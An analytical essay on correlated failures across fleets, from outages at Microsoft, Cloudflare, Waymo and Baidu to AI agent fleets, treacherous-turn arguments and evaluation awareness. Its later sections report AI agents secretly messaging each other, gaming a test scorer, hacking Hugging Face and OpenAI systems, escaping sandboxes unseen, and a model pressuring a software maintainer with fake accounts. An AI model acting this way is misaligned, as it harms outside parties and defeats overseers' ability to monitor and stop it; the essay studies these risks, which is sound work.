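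A canary could not have caught this fault on any day except leap day. Even then, comparing the new version with the old would have shown no difference in the certificates, because both versions had the bug. Microsoft could not restore a sound earlier version either, so engineers had to write, test and distribute a correction, which took until ten hours after the first failures. In seven clusters, they rushed out an incompatible package that disconnected every virtual machine, including healthy ones. The last services recovered more than 34 hours after the trigger.

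### A staged change with an unstaged result: Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network stands between many websites and their visitors. It includes a machine-learning model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A file lists the model's features, which are the traits of a request used to calculate the score. Every five minutes, a database query produced a fresh copy of this file, which then went to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

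On 18 November 2025 engineers changed access permissions in the database, one part at a time. According to Cloudflare (2025), a query then began to return duplicate entries, and the file it generated grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that handled web traffic had a fixed limit of 200 features and crashed when it loaded the file.

The gradual change made the failure harder to understand. The query produced a bad file when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, and a good file otherwise. Every file went to the entire network, so the network failed and recovered every few minutes. Software does not usually fail that way, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time by coincidence, and this seemed to confirm their suspicion.

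An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors reached customers. The engineers were not confident that the file was responsible until 13:37, and a good version was not in place everywhere until 14:30. Most of the roughly three-hour response was spent finding the cause.

The same file also affected customers whose traffic still ran through an older version of the software. The new version crashed, but the older one kept running and silently gave every request a score of zero. This marked human visitors as bots, so websites that blocked bots turned many people away.

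A similar failure happened seventeen days later. Cloudflare was releasing a change in stages when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They switched the tool off, which must have looked like the safer of the two changes because no customer used it. But they did this through a separate system that did not release changes in stages, and the network failed for 28 percent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes.

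Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the company had finished a large project to prevent such failures. Configuration and data files now go out in stages by default, with automatic monitoring and rollback. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* says one reason other companies have not done the same is that staging every configuration file is a lot of work, and nobody notices when it succeeds. It also describes an outage at the monitoring company Datadog that followed an operating-system update. The update reached Datadog's machines worldwide within one time window, so running on three cloud providers did not protect the company.

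### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer has to stage every change that affects a model's behaviour, including changes to the system prompt, tools, safety filters and server settings as well as the weights. A developer who spends a week releasing new weights may change the prompt for everyone in an evening. A line of prompt text can look too harmless to need a canary, as CrowdStrike's file did. Grok's antisemitic posts followed a change to the code around the model, and one of the faults in Claude Code was a single instruction about the length of answers.

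AI models can also have dormant faults and faults that the old version shares. Successive models from one company may have much of their training in common. If both the new model and its predecessor mishandle a certain event, a canary will show no difference between them, and rolling back will not help. Microsoft needed ten hours to write and distribute a correction to a date calculation, and retraining a model usually takes longer. It is also harder to be sure that retraining has fixed the fault.

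The software companies had an easier task in other respects. Their programs mostly produced visible errors when they failed, whereas a faulty model normally fails without them, as Cloudflare's older software did. Comparison with a control group is also less clear for a model. Lindon and colleagues note that a new version of a program is often not expected to affect the metrics, so any difference is suspicious. A new model changes the wording of almost every reply, and the developer must decide which differences are faults.

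The engineers could also read their code. Google's engineers found the cause in ten minutes, CrowdStrike's could check every other type of instruction for the same mismatch, and Microsoft's could search for similar mistakes with dates. Nobody can yet search a model's weights for faults nearly as reliably.

A crashed program usually just stops working, which can be very costly, but a faulty AI agent may keep acting. If 10,000 agents each make one wrong payment a minute, they will make 400,000 in the 40 minutes that Google's response took.

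A server that loaded Cloudflare's bad file crashed every time, but a shared trigger may cause only some instances of a language model to fail, because they have different contexts and random draws. This reduces the number of failures, but the remaining ones still happen at the same time. If 2 percent of 100,000 instances respond badly to an event, there are 2,000 simultaneous failures.

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare could all respond to their outages by releasing data in stages, because the data passed through their own systems. An AI developer can also release changes to prompts and tools in stages. It can test for leap-day faults by setting a test machine's clock to 29 February, but the real date still reaches the whole fleet at once, as does any public event that every instance reads about.

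## Failures set off by an outside event or spread between agents

A fleet can fail all at once, even without a new release or a date bug, when a public event disrupts every instance within the same hour or when agents that exchange messages draw each other into misconduct. In December 2025 a blackout stalled robotaxis across San Francisco. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on another company.

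### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days after the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

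Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to California's regulators. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

The streets did not clear at once. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. In three cases Waymo's cars got in the way of the emergency services:

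- At 2:20 p.m. the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in.
- At 5:14 p.m. a dispatcher sent out an ambulance, which met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocked one of the units. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53.

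The backlog does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, but it fits the other two cases better. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the phone for 53 minutes.

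Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, or nearly two per car if 829 were in the area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops, not cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited the number as stoppages. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the car in the other 63 or so, including some cars already parked out of the way.

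Waymo took weeks to release these numbers. At a conference with regulators on 9 January, it spoke of a "small number of instances" of its cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It first claimed that the stoppage data were confidential, then published the total on 30 January.

Not all the stoppages involved traffic lights. Even if all of them had, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have had no stoppage. An auditor who sampled crossings at random would have found mostly successful driving and little sign of a citywide problem.

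### Why a help desk fails when requests coincide

When requests reach a help desk faster than its staff can answer them, a backlog builds up.

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each moving car asks for help once every two hours on average, and a worker needs a minute to answer. The fleet sends about 400 requests an hour, and ten workers can answer 600. If the cars need help independently of one another, the hourly total has a standard deviation of only about 20, so it will practically never reach 600, and the average wait is a few seconds.

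In a blackout, each moving car might need help every half hour. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 1,600 requests an hour. But a waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue grows only until the remaining cars send as many as the staff can answer:

moving cars × requests per moving car per hour = 600

At two requests per hour for each moving car, 300 cars end up moving and 500 waiting. The staff answer 600 requests an hour, so each car waits 50 minutes. The queue reaches about 430 cars after an hour.

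| A moving car asks for help every | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for each car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Almost none | A few seconds |
| 1 hour | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 50 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 650 | 65 minutes |

Doubling the usual rate of requests raises the wait from seconds to 20 minutes. The wait gives little warning of this, because it would still average less than a minute with the staff busy 90 percent of the time. A manager would learn more from tracking how busy the staff are.

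This desk could manage with seven workers on an ordinary day, but it would need 27 to prevent a lasting queue during the blackout. Few companies would pay 20 extra people to sit idle the rest of the time. Growth also makes the desk look safer than it is, because a larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare staff when requests are independent and average out, but not when they have a common cause.

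Waymo's experience fits this account. The company introduced the confirmation requests early, out of caution, and they caused no such trouble in smaller outages. By December 2025 both the fleet and the outage were larger. It is unclear how far demand exceeded capacity, because Waymo's representatives declined to say at the March hearing how many remote workers the company has per car.

The actual delays may have been longer than those in a simple queue. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated soon after the blackout that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Workers who answer requests in order of arrival may then spend their time on cars that can't move until another car does.

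Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. The alert should shorten the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. Marking the region probably helps more, because it reduces the number of requests.

Both measures apply only to blackouts. In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that an earthquake would have been a bigger problem. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff for large-scale failures. Koopman and Cummings both wanted further permit requirements for companies whose fleets exceed a certain size.

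The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that refer unusual decisions to a human reviewer. If some event makes thousands of them uncertain in the same hour, most will wait a long time, and their developer must decide beforehand what they do while they wait. An agent that stops delays its work, and stopping can be hazardous, as it was at San Francisco's intersections. An agent that goes ahead after a time limit acts without human review just when unusual decisions are most common. Reviewers who speed up to clear the queue will probably miss more mistakes.

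### The halt in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some in fast-moving traffic. They were a substantial part of Baidu's local fleet, which numbered in the hundreds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, police began to receive reports at around 9 p.m. and knew of no injuries. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road.

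Police attributed the failure to a "system malfunction", based on a preliminary investigation. That could mean a fault in the cars' own software or the loss of a service they all relied on, so it doesn't establish whether anything outside the fleet set off the failure. In San Francisco the cause was public, and most stalled cars could continue driving once somebody responded to them.

Human help fell short in Wuhan too. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and when the passenger pressed the emergency button, they were told that staff were on their way. A rescue team large enough for occasional breakdowns would have had trouble reaching 100 cars at once, though the published account does not give the number of people Baidu had available.

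### Correlated automation failure

In these cases the cars mostly failed side by side. Failures can also cause one another. Paul Christiano, who later formulated the low-stakes condition, described an extreme version in *What failure looks like* (2019) and called it a "correlated automation failure". The scenario runs as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. Some of the resulting systems seek influence, because influence is useful for many goals and good performance is a way to get it.
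2. As long as people can correct or replace such systems, they behave well. People catch the clumsy ones, and the subtler ones remain.
3. Society hands over more and more of its work, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together.
4. The incentives of the influence-seeking systems then change. They have more to gain from holding influence after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.
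5. A shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, makes a few systems go wrong.
6. Their failures enlarge the disturbance. Other systems find themselves in conditions unlike those of their training and fail as well, and frightened people make further mistakes.

The last two steps do not depend on influence-seeking. Systems that are merely unreliable in unfamiliar conditions could set off the same cascade, but would have no reason to prolong it. Christiano also thought people might have little warning, because if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt them to prepare for a large one.

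Richard Ngo questioned the fourth step, arguing that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to restrain one another. Ngo noted that all the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but that this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that strong coordination may be unnecessary, since many Chinese military commanders became warlords around the same time in the early twentieth century without it. Systems might also act because they expected humans to take back their influence.

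In the same discussion, Christiano's median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he did not present the scenario as the most likely future.

### The July 2026 agent incident

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to decide what safeguards they need. One test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness. Each agent is supposed to work alone, without internet access, and OpenAI turns off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. In July 2026, agents in this test communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

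The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the records of about 1,300 agents.

Much of the trouble started with tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, these made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They tended to look in the same places because most were copies of one research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

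#### Warnings before July

The misconduct began well before the attack. On 12 May, during training, an agent looking for a missing file left a note for other agents in an internal service for installing software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. On 26 May an internal team observed an agent using the board and also observed cases of forbidden internet access.

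On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and learned of the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. OpenAI's staff investigated, found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline and rebuilt it, which erased the board. The incident response leaders did not yet understand how important the messages were. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

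The rebuild had removed the old board without changing the model, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the old board, and later found that this training had rewarded some unauthorised communication.

#### How participation grew

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted the first message on what became the main board. Within three hours 53 agents had posted there, and within six hours 76 had. More joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

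For two days the agents mostly worked on deceiving the test's automated scorer. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. Some agents began to organise the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, mainly because agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them posted working login details that it had found exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July agents extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and participation rose steeply from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to most of them by the afternoon. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined, some perhaps only briefly, and the total reached about 700. In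 their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the common effort.

#### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents but could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it.

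OpenAI played no known part in ending the attack. The alert that started its response came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC and concerned suspicious activity on its own systems. The next day its staff found evidence linking their agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The detection latency depends on what counts as the onset:

| Onset | Time until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | 68 days |
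| First message after the rebuild, 8 July | 11 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 8 days |

Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

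#### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and colleagues could trace well over 95 percent of the board's relevant messages to agents in their records, so their count of participants is probably close. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Copies of that model also made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreed scope did not cover how well its safeguards worked.

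OpenAI says the agents ran without the protections in its products. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Customers' agents are therefore much less likely to behave this way, but the agents a developer runs internally can evidently harm outsiders too.

The incident also bears on Ngo's doubt about coordination. These agents had separate tasks and no prior agreement, yet they built a common organisation within days, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. But they were copies of one model with similar tasks, so they had little reason to compete. Ngo's point was about rival systems with a great deal to lose, and the incident provides little evidence about those.

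### What a monitor could see beforehand

When misconduct spreads from agent to agent, the early cases can give a developer time to act. Suppose that the number of agents involved doubles every two hours in a fleet of 10,000, and that the developer notices when ten have joined. After a delay of D hours, the number is

10 × 2^(D/2)

until the fleet runs out. A delay of four hours means 40 agents, and one of ten hours means 320. After 20 hours practically the whole fleet has joined. As with a wide onset spread, a faster response protects most of the fleet.

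The real growth was less regular. The board gained 53 agents in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three, then grew again as new batches arrived. The attack spread much faster than the board, because by then hundreds of agents were reading the same messages. A monitor that flagged only attacks on outside companies would have left a few hours to respond before most of the agents on the board joined in, while one that flagged unauthorised messages would have left about two and a half days between the first message on 8 July and the first data taken from Hugging Face.

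OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to more of its training and tests, and says the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. People can also receive a true warning and let the agents continue, as they did after the alert of 27 June. In this case, the better monitor may matter less than OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

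A shared event may cause no early failures, but a developer can still look for weaknesses that it would expose. Waymo could have used smaller outages to measure how often a car asks for help at a dark signal, then multiplied that rate by the number of cars and signals in a third of the city to get a rough forecast of the load. The hotline had already failed on a smaller scale. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The city now wants regulators to require emergency plans and joint exercises, which could reveal such limits before a disaster.

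These methods work only for events that somebody has thought of. They are also less informative about language models, because an unfamiliar event may change what the agents do as well as how often they ask for help.

An outside event can also speed up a failure that spreads. In the fleet where the number of agents involved doubles every two hours, a failure takes about 20 hours to grow from ten agents to 10,000. If a blackout or a piece of news starts the same misconduct in 1,000 agents at once, it spreads to the rest of the fleet in less than seven hours.

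## Models that behave differently when a rare condition is met

A fault's trigger can be an external event such as a blackout, which is easy to recognise once it has happened. It can also be a conclusion the model reaches, such as that it could get away with something, or that an emergency justifies breaking a rule. A developer can't know in advance when the model will reach such a conclusion, and may not be able to stage the trigger, because a model clever enough to reach the conclusion may also recognise a test. Two thought experiments explore how such a conclusion could start the fault in many instances at the same time, one for a model with bad aims and the other for a model with good aims.

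### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn" of an AI whose aims conflict with its developers' aims. While the AI is weak, it cooperates because open defiance would get it corrected or shut down. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has a reason to cooperate, and it turns on the people who built it. Bostrom was criticising a plan to keep an AI in a sealed environment and release it if it behaves well, since friendly and unfriendly AIs would both pass that test.

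Bostrom also imagined how a society might come to trust such a system. For years, each generation of AI causes fewer accidents than the last, as when smarter self-driving cars crash less often. People conclude that smarter AI is safer and that the old warnings were silly. The trend is real, but the systems that produced it were not clever enough to have a reason to behave well now and misbehave later.

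Bostrom wrote mainly about a single AI. Applied to a fleet, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model's conduct depends on its estimate of the chance that defiance would succeed.
2. That estimate is low in every situation the developer audits.
3. The copies reach a high estimate at about the same time.
4. The harm they then do becomes irreversible before the developer can stop them.

The first premise can be written as a threshold. Suppose success is worth B to the model and failure costs it C, each compared with continued cooperation. If q is the chance of success, defiance pays on average when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means

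q > C ÷ (B + C)

If a model with bad aims would lose 99 times as much from failure as it would gain from success, it won't act on those aims until its estimated chance of success reaches 99 percent. At 60 or even 90 percent, it acts just like a model with good aims. Under premise 2, a clean audit is therefore as uninformative as a clean record from a date-triggered model before its trigger date, and there are no near misses to extrapolate from.

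*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies a similar worry to AI agents that defend critical infrastructure with broad network access. An agent that cooperated in testing could collect login details and resist shutdown once deployed. Developers also used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them, which would give a deceptive model a chance to tamper with its own evaluation.

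Premise 3 is not necessary if a single instance can do irreversible harm. Timing matters when success requires many instances or when the harm adds up from small acts.

Premise 4 depends less on the model's motives than on what its instances can access and how quickly people respond. For example, the OpenAI agents that gained administrator control over part of the company's infrastructure in July 2026 were mostly trying to score well on a test.

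### Early attempts as a warning

A model learns to judge its own chances of success gradually. Before it can do this well, it will probably sometimes try too early and fail where people can see it.

A large fleet helps the developer because it gives the model more chances to act prematurely. Suppose a fleet handles 10 million interactions a day, and one in 1,000 gives the instance some opening for serious misconduct. That makes 3.65 million openings a year. To have a 95 percent chance of getting through the year without a premature attempt, the model would have to misjudge its chances no more than about once in 70 million openings. That would be hard for a system that still makes mistakes in ordinary work.

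Defenders of the argument can reply that only a large misjudgement would matter. If the true chance of success is 10 percent and the AI's threshold for acting is 99 percent, a slightly optimistic estimate won't change its decision. But the threshold may be lower for one copy among thousands, since the others can carry on if the developer shuts it down. Bostrom noted that an AI might be indifferent to its own end if it expected a successor with similar aims. However, a failed attempt can alert the developer to the whole fleet, which makes failure more damaging.

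People must also interpret the warning correctly. A failed attempt can look like a bug, or like a model trying too hard to finish a task, so staff may let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

Correcting the model is also difficult. If the developer trains it against every attempted attack that is caught, the model may lose the aim behind the attacks, or it may only learn to wait until one is more likely to succeed. The attempts stop in either case, so their absence doesn't show which happened. Several models made clumsy attacks in 2026, which is a good reason to doubt that a treacherous turn would come without warning. This evidence is less reassuring about a later model whose training has removed the clumsiness.

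### Whether the timing would scatter

One instance may be translating a menu while another has administrator access to a bank's systems. Their estimates of success would presumably cross the threshold on different days, if at all, so the first attempts would give the developer time to stop the rest, as in the fleet whose failures were spread over ten days.

But a common cause could raise all the estimates together. The developer might give every instance more powerful tools on the same day, or newspapers might report that the developer's monitoring system had broken down.

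Each instance's estimate may also depend on what it expects the other copies to do. Suppose success requires 1,000 of a fleet's 10,000 instances. An instance that expects to act alone puts the chance of success near zero and cooperates, so if they all expect to act alone, nothing happens. If they all expect the others to act, they put the chance high and act. A conspicuous public event could shift the fleet from cooperating to acting, without any exchange of messages, if instances notice it and expect other copies to notice it too. In Artificial Wasteland's small experiment, forty copies of one model all picked the number 37 without any contact.

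But picking a moment for a revolt is much harder than picking a number. An instance that misreads the event acts alone and fails, which warns the developer. Many instances cannot see the news. If only one in twenty can, 500 instances act in this example, which is too few. Premise 3 looks weak for a fleet with varied tasks and little access to current events. It is more plausible for thousands of agents with the same job, permissions and stream of information.

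### Whether motives would leak

A model with hostile aims might also reveal them in ordinary work. If narrow training often has broad effects, as Anthropic reports, a hidden aim is unlikely to affect only one rare decision. The model's written reasoning might reveal the aim too. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their attack on Hugging Face while carrying it out.

The reply is that a model that misbehaves seriously only under a rare condition has little to gain from misbehaving in small ways, and that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests models before their release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,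 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

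In another test, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. One was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64 percent of its test runs. When it did try to escape from the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

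Leaks are therefore most likely when misconduct takes long planning, as a joint plot by thousands of instances probably would, and least likely when an instance can decide on a short, simple act without writing anything down.

### A forged report and an emergency rule

A fleet could also fail together because its developer tried to make it good. Suppose a developer trains its model to follow instructions except in a grave emergency, when it may refuse or override its principals (the people and organisations it takes instructions from). A convincing forged news report then claims that a criminal group has seized control of the developer and is about to use its systems against the public. The report reaches every instance within an hour.

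Human employees with the same rule would respond more slowly and less uniformly, because some would be asleep and others would call a colleague or remember a similar hoax. Suppose 10,000 of them would see the report, and 2,000 would eventually believe it and act. If those 2,000 acted at a steady rate over two days and the employer exposed the forgery after three hours, about 125 would have acted by then.

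For 10,000 copies of one model, the one-in-five chance applies to the model more than to each copy. Real instances would be less uniform, but in the extreme case there is an 80 percent chance that none of them believes the report and a 20 percent chance that they all do. The average number of believers is 2,000, the same as for the employees if nobody exposes the forgery. But if the instances do believe the report, all 10,000 act within the hour, and the correction arrives two hours too late.

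A forger with access to one instance can also test drafts on it in private to see which ones work. A company's human staff have no duplicates to practise on in this way. If each draft had an independent one-in-five chance of working, twenty drafts would give the forger about a 99 percent chance of finding one that did, and it would probably work on the other copies too.

Anthropic's constitution rules out the overriding half of the imagined rule. Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight above its broader ethical principles for now, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. Claude should not undermine the people who legitimately act as a check on it, for example when they tell it to stop, though this does not mean blind obedience. The constitution's discussion of apparent fraud gives reasons that apply well to the forged report: an instance often cannot verify a claim, take time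 to reflect or consult a trusted colleague, and somebody may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention.

### Refusing together and acting together

The forged report could cause a mass refusal, in which the fleet's instances stop doing the work their principals asked for. It could also cause a mass action, in which they do things nobody asked for, such as locking accounts, moving money or shutting staff out of their computers. Refusing an order to stop counts as mass action, because the instance carries on with whatever it was doing.

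A mass refusal usually does less damage. Once the forgery is discovered, the instances can go back to work, whereas money they have moved may be gone. The harm from a refusal is also limited to the loss of the work left undone. That loss can still be large, as San Francisco's stalled robotaxis showed, and a fleet that dispatches ambulances should not stop working because of a news story.

Anthropic makes a strong case for joint refusal in a real emergency in the "many hands" passage of the constitution. People trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, and they fail if enough of those people refuse. AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of those hands and to refuse to help with such a seizure of power,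 even if Anthropic asks.

The copies' tendency to decide alike is an advantage here. A plotter who needs 1,000 human soldiers has to find 1,000 willing people, but one who uses a model can repeat a request until an instance agrees. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts would give a 95 percent chance that at least one instance complied, and the plotter could then reuse the conversation that worked. Refusal is an effective check only if nearly all instances refuse, so making their judgement more varied would weaken resistance to a real coup, even though it would also reduce the effect of a forgery.

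The difference between refusing and acting offers a better way out. Let π be the probability that a report convincing enough to trigger the rule is true. A response that saves V in a real emergency and costs c in a false one is worthwhile on average if

π > c ÷ (V + c)

If a needless refusal does a thousandth of the harm that a justified one prevents, refusal makes sense whenever π is above about 0.1 percent. Overriding makes sense only when π is above 50 percent, if a needless override does as much harm as a justified one prevents. The rule also lowers π, because it gives forgers a reason to write convincing reports.

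The constitution sets about the same limit. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or otherwise taken over the normal chain of authority, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. This rules out the worst outcome of the forged report but not a sudden halt of the whole fleet, which somebody might want to cause for its own sake.

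### What models do when they suspect a test

Developers can learn from tests how a model would respond to such situations only if it behaves similarly in tests and in use. This is increasingly uncertain because models often recognise tests. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated or whether the suspicion changed its behaviour, but it leaves only 4 percent of runs without that suspicion for comparison.

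Anthropic has looked for such an effect inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how reviewers examined transcripts of automated audits with tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, they found signs that it treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The shares for three earlier Claude models were between 32 and 36 percent. The published results do not show how large the influence was or whether it made the model's conduct better or worse. cheema also quotes the constitution's request that Claude behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

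A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. An auditor who disclosed the test in this way would have underestimated the cheating on this task almost fivefold. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The author, who did the work in a couple of days on a single artificial task, calls it tentative.

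OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings when acting as agents, then compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning referred to being under evaluation in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

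The explanation may be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they may have mistaken a genuine warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

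A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real conduct is always somewhat worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was informative about which model was safer, but much less informative about how often any of them would fail. OpenAI accepts that some serious failures may occur only under conditions its tests do not include. It gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for such failures by changing the task, watching the response and trying again.

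### AISI's replays of its July incident

The most detailed study of one model's misconduct under altered conditions is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which followed an accident during testing. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, according to the assessment, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

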